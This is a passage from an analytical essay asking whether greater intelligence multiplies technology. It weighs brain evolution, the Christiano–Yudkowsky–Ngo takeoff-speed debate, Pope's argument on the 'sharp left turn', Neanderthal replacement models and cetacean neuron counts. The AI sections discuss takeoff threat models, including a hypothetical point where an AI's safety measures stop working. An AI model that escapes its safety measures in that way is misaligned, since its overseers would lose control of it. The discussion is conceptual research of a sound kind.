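The exponent is positive for every *s* between 0 and 1, so a brain that becomes more efficient also becomes larger, even though the return on thinking is diminishing. For the brain to grow fourfold, its efficiency must rise fourfold if *s* = ½, but only twofold if *s* = ⅔. Nobody knows how much more efficient ancestral brains became, so we can't infer *s* from the fourfold growth. The growth is evidence against a very flat return, such as a logarithmic one, under which greater efficiency would have left brain size unchanged, but it doesn't show the steep return that premise 4 needs.

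Brains could also have grown for a reason unrelated to better algorithms. If food became more plentiful, the rest of the body could spare more energy for a large brain.

Selection also favours traits that leave more offspring, which need not be the traits that improve technology. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child, while an ancestor who was good at outwitting rivals could have had many children without ever improving a tool. Yudkowsky also accepts that the benefit of larger brains may have levelled off recently. Large heads make childbirth dangerous, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Human brains could therefore probably have grown somewhat larger, but selection does not seem to have favoured this.

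### Christiano's objection: apes never had to be engineers

The best-known argument for the second reading comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay by Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety. It is about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect an abrupt takeoff often cite chimpanzees and humans as a precedent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes Christiano's reply to them at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the *changing selection pressures* argument.

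Christiano says natural selection did not primarily favour chimpanzees that could make technology, do science or accumulate culture. The abilities a chimpanzee needs only partly overlap with the abilities needed for these activities. There may therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees far better at technology, but that selection never made because they would not have given any chimpanzee more offspring. The traits that selection favours also change with the environment. When selection begins to favour a previously neglected skill, that skill can improve very fast because all the easy improvements are still available.

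Christiano gives two reasons why selection would neglect culture in particular. Selection cannot favour a skill that will matter only to an animal's remote descendants. It also acts on individuals, while most of the benefit of accumulated knowledge goes to the group, and someone who teaches the next generation gains almost nothing personally. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they have a strong incentive to make any change that greatly increases usefulness early. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

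This is mostly compatible with Yudkowsky's account of brain growth, although the two seem to conflict. If brains grew because thinking was an advantage, then selection favoured thinking in the human line for a very long time. Thinking could have been favoured because it helped people hunt or manage their rivals, without selection ever favouring an aptitude for chemistry. Technology would then be a by-product of an ability that evolved for other purposes, and we could infer little from the history of the brain about how hard technology-building was to evolve.

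*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that aiming directly at intelligence might make jumps more likely. The essay pictures all possible designs as a landscape with slopes and cliffs. Natural selection explores it in small steps, as does *gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network in whatever direction improves its score fastest. Both methods move towards steep ground, so a search for intelligence should meet more cliffs in intelligence than a search for something else. The essay adds that AI developers have no true measure of intelligence and optimise narrow stand-ins, such as skill at a particular task.

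The point about stand-ins is more damaging to Christiano, because a developer who measures the wrong thing can leave a skill undeveloped for years, as selection did. Steepness matters less than it seems to, because a process that aims directly at a sudden jump in ability will reach it early, while the rest of the system is still crude. The jump will then achieve less than it would in an animal that already has a chimpanzee's memory, vision and social sense. One commenter on the essay defends Christiano by arguing that selection for general intelligence may have begun very late and then made fast but continuous progress. On that view there was no sudden jump, and human evolution provides little evidence about AI either way.

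### Would a simple change to chimpanzees have been enough?

Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, which he considers 50% likely. In his view, chimpanzees already have good general and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. No animal other than humans has even a rudimentary language, including parrots, which have no physical trouble forming words. Ngo estimates how likely each of three explanations for this is to be the main one, and only one of them clearly fits Christiano's argument.

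| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What steady selection for culture would probably have produced |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human abilities of other kinds | 40% | Still a late and rapid rise |
| It would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | An earlier, more gradual rise |
| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% | Still a late and rapid rise |

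The case for the first explanation is partly arithmetic. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes down a chain of about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong. That is ten learners at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. Ngo takes this idea from work by Lewis and Laland, who found that the usefulness of culture increases much faster than the accuracy of copying. If a species' memory and attention improved steadily, its culture could therefore grow quite suddenly, even if selection favoured the same traits throughout. Larger social groups might have had a similar effect, since they give each person more people to learn from.

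The second explanation relies on the fact that culture requires at least two individuals. Speech is useless without a listener, and a listener risks being lied to. But many animals have evolved ways of helping each other despite similar problems, often starting among relatives, and Laland thinks language began that way too. Ngo still gives this explanation the most weight, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, though nobody has tried it. The third explanation is the hardest to judge, because an infant's talent for learning language seems very sophisticated but may have developed from existing abilities.

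Second, Ngo asks whether people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and he puts the probability at only 30%. The field of AI largely gave up on neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing an early type of neural network. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. A delay can make the eventual jump larger. If a new idea works better with more computing power, and computing power keeps getting cheaper, then an idea found ten years late will have a much bigger effect than it would have had on time.

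He mentions one point that supports Christiano's view and has no parallel in nature. People can do whatever an AI system does badly, so a system with uneven abilities can already be useful, whereas an animal has to do everything itself or die. This seems a good reason to expect the *economic value* of AI to rise more smoothly than its abilities do.

Christiano's full argument needs a yes to both questions. If they were independent, Ngo's estimates would give the argument a 15% chance of working, though Ngo doesn't multiply them himself and describes the numbers as very rough. He finds the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and says that writing about it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

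### Yudkowsky's replies

In their debate over Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that technology was not the goal of natural selection. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the precedent more impressive, because brains that selection improved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans also proved good enough for nuclear physics and metallurgy. Selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them, so he reasons that some fairly small change in design must bring all these fields within reach together. He describes a space of possible minds in which "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

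He particularly objects to the idea that a nearly complete design should have a nearly complete effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He notes that no chimpanzees build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and no monkey drives a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. The 95% is a guess, and he chose business examples that suit him, but chimpanzees are a real case of a small difference in design with enormous consequences.

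He also objects that Christiano is arguing from ignorance, because showing that evolution differs from AI development in some way does not establish that AI will progress smoothly. This is fair. But if chimpanzees were bad at technology because evolution hadn't selected for it, their failure is weak evidence that AI will jump, even if there are other reasons to expect a jump.

Yudkowsky also concedes more than his tone suggests. He agrees that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when designers are aiming for it. He finds it "very plausibly true" that AI will first become general at a cruder stage than apes did, and so will be weaker than humans at that point. But he denies that it must then stay weak for years, because the owners of a promising AI system can give it a hundred times the computing power, whereas an ape that became slightly more general could not acquire a brain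 a hundred times the size.

Christiano asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its abilities in ten seconds, and not earlier, when doubling them takes a year. He compared this to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, when the obvious prediction is that it overtakes biological evolution once the two are equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory that had happened. Christiano did not name a date, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a common scale for genetic and cultural change.

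### Pope's argument: knowledge that died with its owner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives a rough scale of this kind. The *sharp left turn* is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this turn often cite human evolution as a precedent, but Pope thinks the human case had a cause that AI development lacks.

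Pope argues that in most species, each animal learns a great deal during its life, but that learning is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If humans pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On his account, brains had been improving gradually all along, but this hardly mattered until culture made use of the vast amount of learning that had been going to waste.

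AI training has no such store, according to Pope. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large model, rather than training billions of short-lived models and discarding them all to make one small adjustment to the design. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little because new models use so much more computing power than old ones. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the latest.

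The figure of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with prehistory. It implies that one generation of culture is equivalent to two million years of genetic evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 15,000 generations, yet technology changed very slowly for most of that time. Either one brain update accomplishes far less than one round of natural selection, or early humans kept much less than one ten-thousandth of what they learned.

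The weakest step in the argument is the claim that everything an ape learned was lost when it died. Chimpanzees learn nut-cracking from their elders, so apes could already pass on some of what they learned. If so much useful knowledge was available, it is odd that no other species accumulated more of it. Something else must have changed in humans. It may have been brains that had more knowledge worth passing on, more accurate copying, or a culture in which ideas began to build on each other and opened up new possibilities such as fire and trade. Pope says that evolution becomes irrelevant to AI *if* we understand why humans advanced so quickly and the cause is absent from AI, but this condition is not met because the cause is still in dispute.

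Pope could answer that apes pass on their habits but not their improvements to them, which die with each animal. This fits the evidence on cumulative culture better than his original wording. But it makes the individual brain matter again, because an animal has to understand a technique fairly well to improve it. Pope holds that human generality came from a growing stock of knowledge, not from a small change to the brain. But chimpanzees raised in human homes had access to much of that knowledge and learned very little of it.

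Pope's claim about AI is also open to doubt. A language model normally learns nothing lasting from what it works out in conversation unless its developers later train on the text. Saved notes preserve some of this knowledge, but much of it is still lost. Pope allows that a fast takeoff could come instead from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly release a process many times faster than anything before it.

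### How abrupt the gap was, and how large

Christiano writes that his main disagreement with believers in a fast takeoff is "about what will happen before we have a superintelligent AI", not about what such an AI would do. He counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the 2021 exchange he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. His belief in a slow takeoff is therefore not a prediction that more intelligence will bring little technology.

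So the debate combines two questions: how suddenly the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened, and how wide it became. If natural selection had favoured technology-building in apes for ten million years, there would probably have been a long series of species, each with slightly better tools than the last, and no sudden rise at the end. But humans at the end of the series could still have built rockets that chimpanzees at the beginning could not. Christiano's objection is a good reason to doubt that the abruptness will repeat itself, but it has almost no bearing on the width of the gap, which is what premise 4 is about.

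To the extent that Christiano is right about how easily chimpanzees could be improved, comparing them with humans exaggerates how much technology an increase in intelligence alone would bring. Suppose humans have twice the general intelligence of chimpanzees and a thousand times the technology, so that each doubling of intelligence seems to multiply technology by a thousand (*a* is about 10). If breeders could have made chimpanzees a hundred times better at technology without making them more intelligent, then intelligence accounts for only the remaining factor of ten (*a* is about 3.3). A tenfold increase from doubling intelligence is still large, but these numbers are invented and nobody has measured the real ones.

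## Humans and Neanderthals: similar brains, different fates

Humans and chimpanzees differ so much in both intelligence and technology that comparing them cannot show what a small difference in intelligence would do. A comparison with Neanderthals comes closer, because they are the best-known toolmaking species besides our own. They lived in Europe and western Asia from about 350,000 to 40,000 years ago, hunted large animals and had brains as big as ours. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years of their arrival, according to Stanford News (2016). The usual explanation is that modern humans were more intelligent.

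There is surprisingly little evidence that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. If a slight advantage in intelligence does explain why only modern humans survived, it had an enormous effect, and the case that technology rises steeply with intelligence looks stronger. Even then, outlasting Neanderthals doesn't show that modern humans invented more.

### Brain size, shape and genes

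Neanderthal brains averaged roughly 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 in people today. Modern humans who lived at the same time as Neanderthals also had larger brains than we do, so the two species hardly differed in brain size.

Neanderthal braincases did differ from ours in shape, being long and low rather than round. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, compared the insides of fossil skulls and found that the earliest *Homo sapiens* did not have round brains either. Skulls from Morocco that are about 300,000 years old had room for a brain of modern size but were still elongated, and the shape came within today's range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The change may reflect growth in the parietal lobes and the cerebellum, which contribute to attention and coordination, among other things. But a skull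 preserves only the brain's outline, and nobody has shown that a rounder brain improves thinking.

DNA allows a more direct comparison. Pinson and colleagues (2022) studied TKTL1, a gene whose protein differs between the two species by a single amino acid. When they put the modern human version into developing mouse brains, it increased the number of a type of stem cell that produces neurons in the cortex, but the Neanderthal version did not. They also edited human cells to carry the Neanderthal version and grew them into small clumps of brain-like tissue, which produced fewer neurons than usual. They concluded that modern humans probably grew more neurons than Neanderthals in the frontal lobe, which is important for planning.

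In 2023 Herai and colleagues objected that some people alive today carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. Pinson's team replied that they already knew of these rare carriers, who have no obvious impairment, and that the effect on adult brains is a separate question from the effect on developing ones. This reply defends the experiments but leaves them as weak evidence about intelligence, because if people can carry the Neanderthal version without obvious impairment, this gene alone is unlikely to explain a large mental gap.

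### Tar, string, fire and fat

In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) reviewed eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, most of which involve some inferiority, such as worse weapons, a narrower diet or smaller social networks. They compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, since later people had more time to improve their tools. They found that none of the eleven explanations had adequate archaeological support.

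One of these explanations was that only modern humans could make complicated glues. In South Africa, people were mixing plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre by about 70,000 years ago. But Neanderthals were attaching stone flakes to handles with birch tar about 200,000 years ago at Campitello in Italy. Birch tar does not occur naturally. According to Villa and Roebroeks, it is made by heating bark to between 340 and 400°C without letting in air, which is difficult without pottery.

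Schmidt and colleagues weakened this evidence in 2019 by showing that burning bark beside a smooth stone leaves tar that anyone can scrape off. But in 2023, Schmidt and another team studied two pieces of Neanderthal tar from Königsaue in Germany and concluded from their chemistry that Neanderthals had made them underground, with little oxygen. They argued that Neanderthals had probably developed this method from simpler ones, which would make it a case of cumulative culture. Two pieces of tar are limited evidence for that conclusion, but if it is correct, it would put Neanderthals well beyond anything researchers have seen in chimpanzees.

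Hardy and colleagues (2020) described a fragment of string about six millimetres long, stuck to a stone tool from the Abri du Maras in France. The string is about 41,000 to 52,000 years old. Its maker twisted bark fibres into three strands, then twisted the strands together in the opposite direction, which stops them unravelling.

In December 2025, a team led by the British Museum reported in *Nature* that people at Barnham in eastern England were making fire more than 400,000 years ago. The team found heated clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat, and two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint and is rare in the area. The site has no human bones, so the researchers attribute the fires to early Neanderthals based on skulls of similar age from elsewhere in Europe. The fires are older than any known *Homo sapiens*, so they are evidence of what Neanderthals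 or their close relatives could do, but they don't show which species was ahead.

In July 2025, Kindler and colleagues, including Roebroeks, reported in *Science Advances* that Neanderthals were extracting fat from bones on a large scale 125,000 years ago at Neumark-Nord in central Germany. They had smashed the bones of at least 172 large animals into thousands of small pieces and, the researchers believe, heated them in water to release the grease. The evidence that Neanderthals did this is again indirect, but they are the only people known to have lived in the region at that time. The work required planning, because they had to gather the carcasses, fuel and water in one place before they got any fat.

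None of this proves that the two species were equally intelligent. Language, for example, leaves no direct archaeological trace, and a species with much better language could still have made the same scrapers. Villa and Roebroeks note that Neanderthals made bladelets (tiny stone blades), but that these make up only 5% of the tools in some of the relevant layers at one French site. They conclude that both species could make bladelets but differed in how often they did. Still, a species that seldom uses what it invents may be less inventive in practice than one that builds on its inventions.

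### How culture alone could decide the winner

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, suggest how modern humans could have outcompeted Neanderthals without being more intelligent. They start from the standard equations for two species competing for food, in which each species has a *carrying capacity*, the largest population its territory can support. They let this capacity depend on culture, because better tools feed more people, and a larger population invents and preserves more tools.

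A follow-up from the same group, Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, states this in a way that is easy to work through. Suppose that a region can support 4,000 people if at least 1,000 of them have a certain skill, but only 1,900 otherwise. In the long run, the share of people who have the skill is

θ = *δ* / (*γ* + *δ*)

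where *δ* is the rate at which unskilled people work it out and *γ* is the rate at which skilled people lose it. Let θ be one half for both species. A population of 1,900 then has 950 skilled people, which is too few, so it stays small. A population of 4,000 has 2,000 skilled people, so it stays large. The two populations have identical minds, and only their histories determine which is which.

Suppose the two groups compete, and each modern human uses as much of the Neanderthals' food as *b* Neanderthals would. If *b* is 0.5, then 4,000 modern humans use up enough food for 2,000 Neanderthals. The region could support only 1,900 Neanderthals even without competition, so they die out. If *b* is 0.3, the modern humans use up enough food for 1,200 Neanderthals, and some Neanderthals survive alongside them.

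A small difference in intelligence could have the same result. If θ were 0.53 in one species, a population of 1,900 would have 1,007 skilled people, just enough to reach the higher capacity, and it would grow to 4,000. A 6% improvement in learning would more than double the population. Any further improvement would add nothing, because the benefit comes entirely from crossing the threshold. Wakano and colleagues also point out that a higher θ may mean only that the skill is easier to discover or retain, not that the people are cleverer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the winners were more intelligent or just started with more culture.

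The model requires modern humans to have had the better culture when they began competing with Neanderthals. The evidence for this is doubtful, since the two species' tools in the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean coast and nearby inland areas) were indistinguishable before modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

### A model in which nobody has an advantage

That observation about the Levant comes from Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, who do without a cultural advantage as well. Their model works as follows:

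1. Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, *N*, and at first all of them are Neanderthal.
2. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out.
3. A copy of another randomly chosen band takes its place, whichever species it belongs to.
4. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and joins the candidates for the empty place.
5. The process continues until one species is gone.

As long as migration goes only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, even if migrants are rare and neither species has any advantage. If the modern humans in Europe die out, others will arrive from Africa sooner or later, but there are no Neanderthals elsewhere to replace those in Europe.

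On a continent with *N* bands, each newly settled band has about a 1 in *N* chance that its descendants will take over the continent. With 500 bands, a given newcomer has a 99.8% chance of failing. But if we treat the newcomers as independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the first 1,500 succeeds.

Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate to Africa. If bands of both species are equally likely to migrate, the species with the larger population sends out more migrants, and they arrive in a smaller population that is easier to take over. The ratio of the two species' chances of taking over is therefore roughly the square of the ratio of their populations. With ten times as many modern humans as Neanderthals, the odds are almost 100 to 1 in favor of modern humans.

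A modest advantage would probably not have saved the Neanderthals. In small populations, chance can overwhelm natural selection. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that with only hundreds or thousands of individuals, chance could have overwhelmed an advantage of perhaps as much as 1%. So the Neanderthals could have been slightly more intelligent than modern humans and still have disappeared.

Timing is a harder test for the model. Kolodny and Feldman take the two species to have overlapped for about 12,000 years and ask whether random replacement would usually take much longer. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the model only if each territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They also consider populations of 50,000 and 70,000, but divide them into groups of 500 and 1,000, so there are still no more than 100 groups. If 50,000 people lived in bands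 of 50, there would be 1,000 bands, and each territory would have to change hands about ten times as often, or roughly every 50 years. Such rapid turnover is possible, but requiring it makes the model much less plausible.

### Small populations and bad luck

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, tested whether small population size alone, without any competition, could have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. They simulated populations of various sizes, using birth and death rates based on recent hunter-gatherers. Genetic studies suggest an *effective population* of only about 3,000 to 3,900 Neanderthals, although this measures genetic diversity and the number alive was probably larger.

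Inbreeding turned out to matter less than they might have expected. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful recessive genes as modern humans, only the smallest simulated populations, of 50 people, were at risk from inbreeding alone. *Allee effects* were more important. These are the disadvantages of living among too few others, such as having trouble finding a mate. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

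*p* · *N* / (*N* + *A*)

where *N* is the population, *A* is the strength of the effect, and *p* is the share who would give birth in a large population. Vaesen and colleagues set *p* at about a third, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, an *A* of 301 lowers the share to about a quarter, or one birth every four years. That was enough to cause extinction within 10,000 years in all ten of their simulations. Some recent hunter-gatherers have intervals of more than five years between births, so four is not extreme.

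However, nobody has measured *A* for humans or Neanderthals, and the simulated populations were already growing by less than 1% a year, so a small change could push them into decline. The bigger difficulty is that Neanderthals had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years, then disappeared just as modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and isolated them from one another. That would explain the timing without assuming that modern humans were more intelligent.

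A simulation by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann suggests the opposite. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, the simulated Neanderthals disappeared in a realistic way only if modern humans were significantly better at exploiting the available food. Even if Timmermann is right about this advantage, it need not have been mental. His model does not specify the cause, and the possibilities he gives include resistance to disease and higher fertility as well as better hunting.

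Modern humans benefited from greater numbers in both Kolodny and Feldman's two-way model and Vaesen and colleagues' explanation. Wakano and colleagues agree that modern humans were probably more numerous, but say there is no compelling explanation for this. Africa may have supported more people than ice-age Europe. But if greater intelligence made modern humans better at finding food, and this made them more numerous, then intelligence still decided the outcome through its effect on population.

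### Why replacement reveals little about invention

When two populations compete, a small advantage can eventually let one replace the other almost entirely. Suppose a region had ten Neanderthals for every modern human, but modern humans had 1% more surviving children in each generation. After 12,000 years, or about 480 generations, there would be roughly twelve modern humans for every Neanderthal. Slightly better hunting or a slightly stronger immune system could cause this, even though the result would look like overwhelming superiority.

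Replacement has happened within our own species too. Villa and Roebroeks point out that farmers from the Near East displaced Europe's hunter-gatherers about 7,500 years ago, and nobody explains this by saying that the hunter-gatherers were less intelligent. In the Levant, Neanderthals apparently replaced modern humans. Modern humans lived there between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, but for the next 30,000 years or so the only known fossils of either species are Neanderthal. If replacement showed which species was more intelligent, this would suggest that it was the Neanderthals.

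Modern humans produced far more art and more complex tools in Europe around the time the Neanderthals disappeared and over the next 10,000 years. This is probably the best archaeological evidence that they were more inventive than Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the causation may have run the other way, with new surroundings and contact between the two species prompting the burst of invention. They note that the full range of these innovations appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later, although modern humans had already settled there. Modern humans had also gone most of their history without such a burst. The Neanderthals disappeared almost 30,000 years before anyone farmed, so we cannot know what they would have done with the same opportunity.

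It is often unclear whether Neanderthals or modern humans made a particular artifact. The Châtelperronian, a style of blades and ornaments from France and northern Spain, has been central to claims about late Neanderthal invention. But researchers have linked it to Neanderthal bones at only two sites, and *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire* (Gravina, Bachellerie and colleagues, 2018) rejects the link at one of them. Kolodny and Feldman add that archaeologists have sometimes credited finds to modern humans because the finds looked sophisticated. Using such finds to show that modern humans were more sophisticated is circular.

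If Neanderthals were just as intelligent as modern humans, a difference in intelligence did not cause their very different fates, which would be a reason to doubt that intelligence alone explains human dominance. If they were slightly less intelligent, a small gap may have had a large effect on survival, but we still could not infer a large effect on technology. To test premise 4, we would need two species that differ measurably in intelligence and had similar opportunities to invent. We have no measure of the difference in intelligence between Neanderthals and modern humans, and their tools were similar for most of the time that both existed.

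### Is intelligence good for survival?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. He judges biological strategies by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. He finds no sign that more intelligent animals were more likely to survive mass extinctions, and he cites research in which larger-brained mammals faced a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. He also argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it, since it gave us nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. He thinks artificial general intelligence would carry the same danger, even if it shared human goals.

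The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because Klotz compares a whole group of related species with a single one. *Homo sapiens* belongs to the mammals, which have also been around for a long time. Neanderthals are a better match, and by his measure they did about as well as we have so far, since each species has lasted roughly 300,000 years. Their disappearance supports his point that a large brain doesn't guarantee survival, but not his claim that intelligence is self-destructive, because there is no sign that Neanderthals caused their own extinction.

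Klotz admits that 300,000 years is a very short record and that we tend to notice the ancient lineages that survived, not the many simple ones that died out. His argument also challenges the link between intelligence and technology less than its title suggests. He accepts that general intelligence gives a species extraordinary power over its surroundings, and his worry about self-destruction depends on that power, since a species that could not turn thinking into powerful technology could not build nuclear weapons.

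## Dolphins, whales and elephants: large brains without technology

Several kinds of animal have brains at least as heavy as ours and almost no technology. A bottlenose dolphin's brain weighs slightly more than a human's, an African elephant's about three times as much, and a fin whale's about five times as much. Whether these animals count against the argument depends on how intelligent they are. Judging that requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on technology, and researchers have mostly looked for one in measurements of the brain.

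### Counting neurons

Humans have roughly 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported more than twice as many, 37.2 billion, in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large species of dolphin. The neocortex is nearly all of the cortex in such animals. The researchers took one hemisphere from each of ten whales killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands, cut thin sections from it, and counted the neurons inside small, randomly placed frames under a microscope. They counted about 200 neurons per whale and scaled up to estimate the total for the whole neocortex.

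*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human total of 86 billion. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex.

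Recent work gives good reason to doubt the pilot whale figure. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the same method as the elephant study. They ground half of a minke whale's brain, block by block, in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They then counted the nuclei in small samples of the liquid, using an antibody to mark those from neurons. This gave 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, whereas an earlier study of the same species, using microscope frames, had estimated 12.8 billion.

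Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues think the earlier study sampled too little. It counted at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per frame, although the density of neurons in the whale's cortex varies almost fourfold from place to place. Mortensen and colleagues counted about as few neurons. The formula that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues use for whales and their relatives predicts about 3.5 billion cortical neurons for brains as heavy as those of the pilot whales Mortensen and colleagues studied.

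The human figure also varies between studies. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The highest is the fairest comparison for the pilot whale because it comes from an earlier study by Pakkenberg, who also used microscope frames.

| Neurons in the cortex | Microscope frames | Dissolved tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 billion | 16 billion |
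| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion | 3.5 billion (predicted) |
| Minke whale | 13 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | – | 5.6 billion |

One method gives an estimate of nearly twice as many cortical neurons in pilot whales as in humans, and another gives about a fifth as many. The lower figure is more plausible, because dissolving the tissue avoids the sampling problem. But it is a prediction based on one minke whale, whose ancestors separated from those of pilot whales about 30 million years ago. Both teams also had a stake in the result. Herculano-Houzel, a member of the 2025 team, helped to invent the newer method and has long argued that cortical neurons are the best guide to mental ability. Pakkenberg had co-written the study that the 2025 team criticized.

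### Why no single count measures intelligence

Even with an exact count, we would not know how intelligent a dolphin is. Researchers have tried many measures of the brain and rejected several because humans did not come first. Humans have neither the heaviest brain nor the heaviest cortex, and their cortex is less folded than an elephant's. Folding doesn't indicate the number of neurons, since *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that hoofed animals have more folded cortices than primates with similar numbers of neurons.

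Many researchers then turned to the *encephalization quotient*, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size. Humans score 7 or 8, some dolphins more than 4, and the African elephant only 1.3, about the same as a camel. But this measure ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, although apes behave more flexibly.

Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed adding up the neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum. By that measure, an elephant should have about three times the mental capacity of a person. After counting the elephant's neurons, she and her colleagues concluded that the number in the cortex mattered instead, and suggested that the extra cerebellar neurons might control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. They may be right, but if we choose a measure because it ranks animals in the order we expected, we can't use it to check that order.

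Neurons also differ between species. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues note that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer points of contact than a giraffe's, so each one probably receives less information. All of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% in its hoofed relatives. Paul Manger, a co-author, has argued that whales evolved large brains to keep warm as the oceans cooled, not to think better. Other researchers attribute whale brain size to the demands of social life, and the neuron counts do not show which explanation is right.

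Critics of the linear model of intelligence would doubt that any measure could rank these animals. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, says there is no scientific evidence that creatures as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla can be ranked by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but is poor at much else. This is a fair objection to a precise ranking, but we can still judge that a gorilla can learn a wider range of things than a squirrel.

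### What dolphins do

In the best-known case of dolphin tool use, some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, tear sponges from the seabed and wear them over their beaks while they search the sand for buried fish. The sponge protects the beak from sharp stones and stinging animals. Eric Patterson and Janet Mann found in 2011 that fish in this habitat often lack swim bladders, the gas-filled organs that make most fish easy to detect by echolocation. Probing the sand therefore lets these dolphins catch food that others mostly miss.

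In 2005 Michael Krützen and colleagues compared the DNA that dolphins inherit only from their mothers and found that almost all the sponge users belonged to a single maternal line. Neither genes nor local conditions could explain the pattern, so they concluded that the young, mostly daughters, learn the technique from their mothers. Some Shark Bay dolphins also trap fish inside large empty seashells, lift the shells to the surface and shake the fish into their mouths. Sonja Wild and colleagues reported in 2020 that dolphins seem to learn this technique mainly from companions of their own generation.

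Dolphins have both tools and social learning. But the sponges they use as tools are found objects, and nobody has reported dolphins reshaping them or improving the method over generations. Sponge use is not cumulative culture in the strict sense, because one dolphin could presumably have discovered the whole technique alone.

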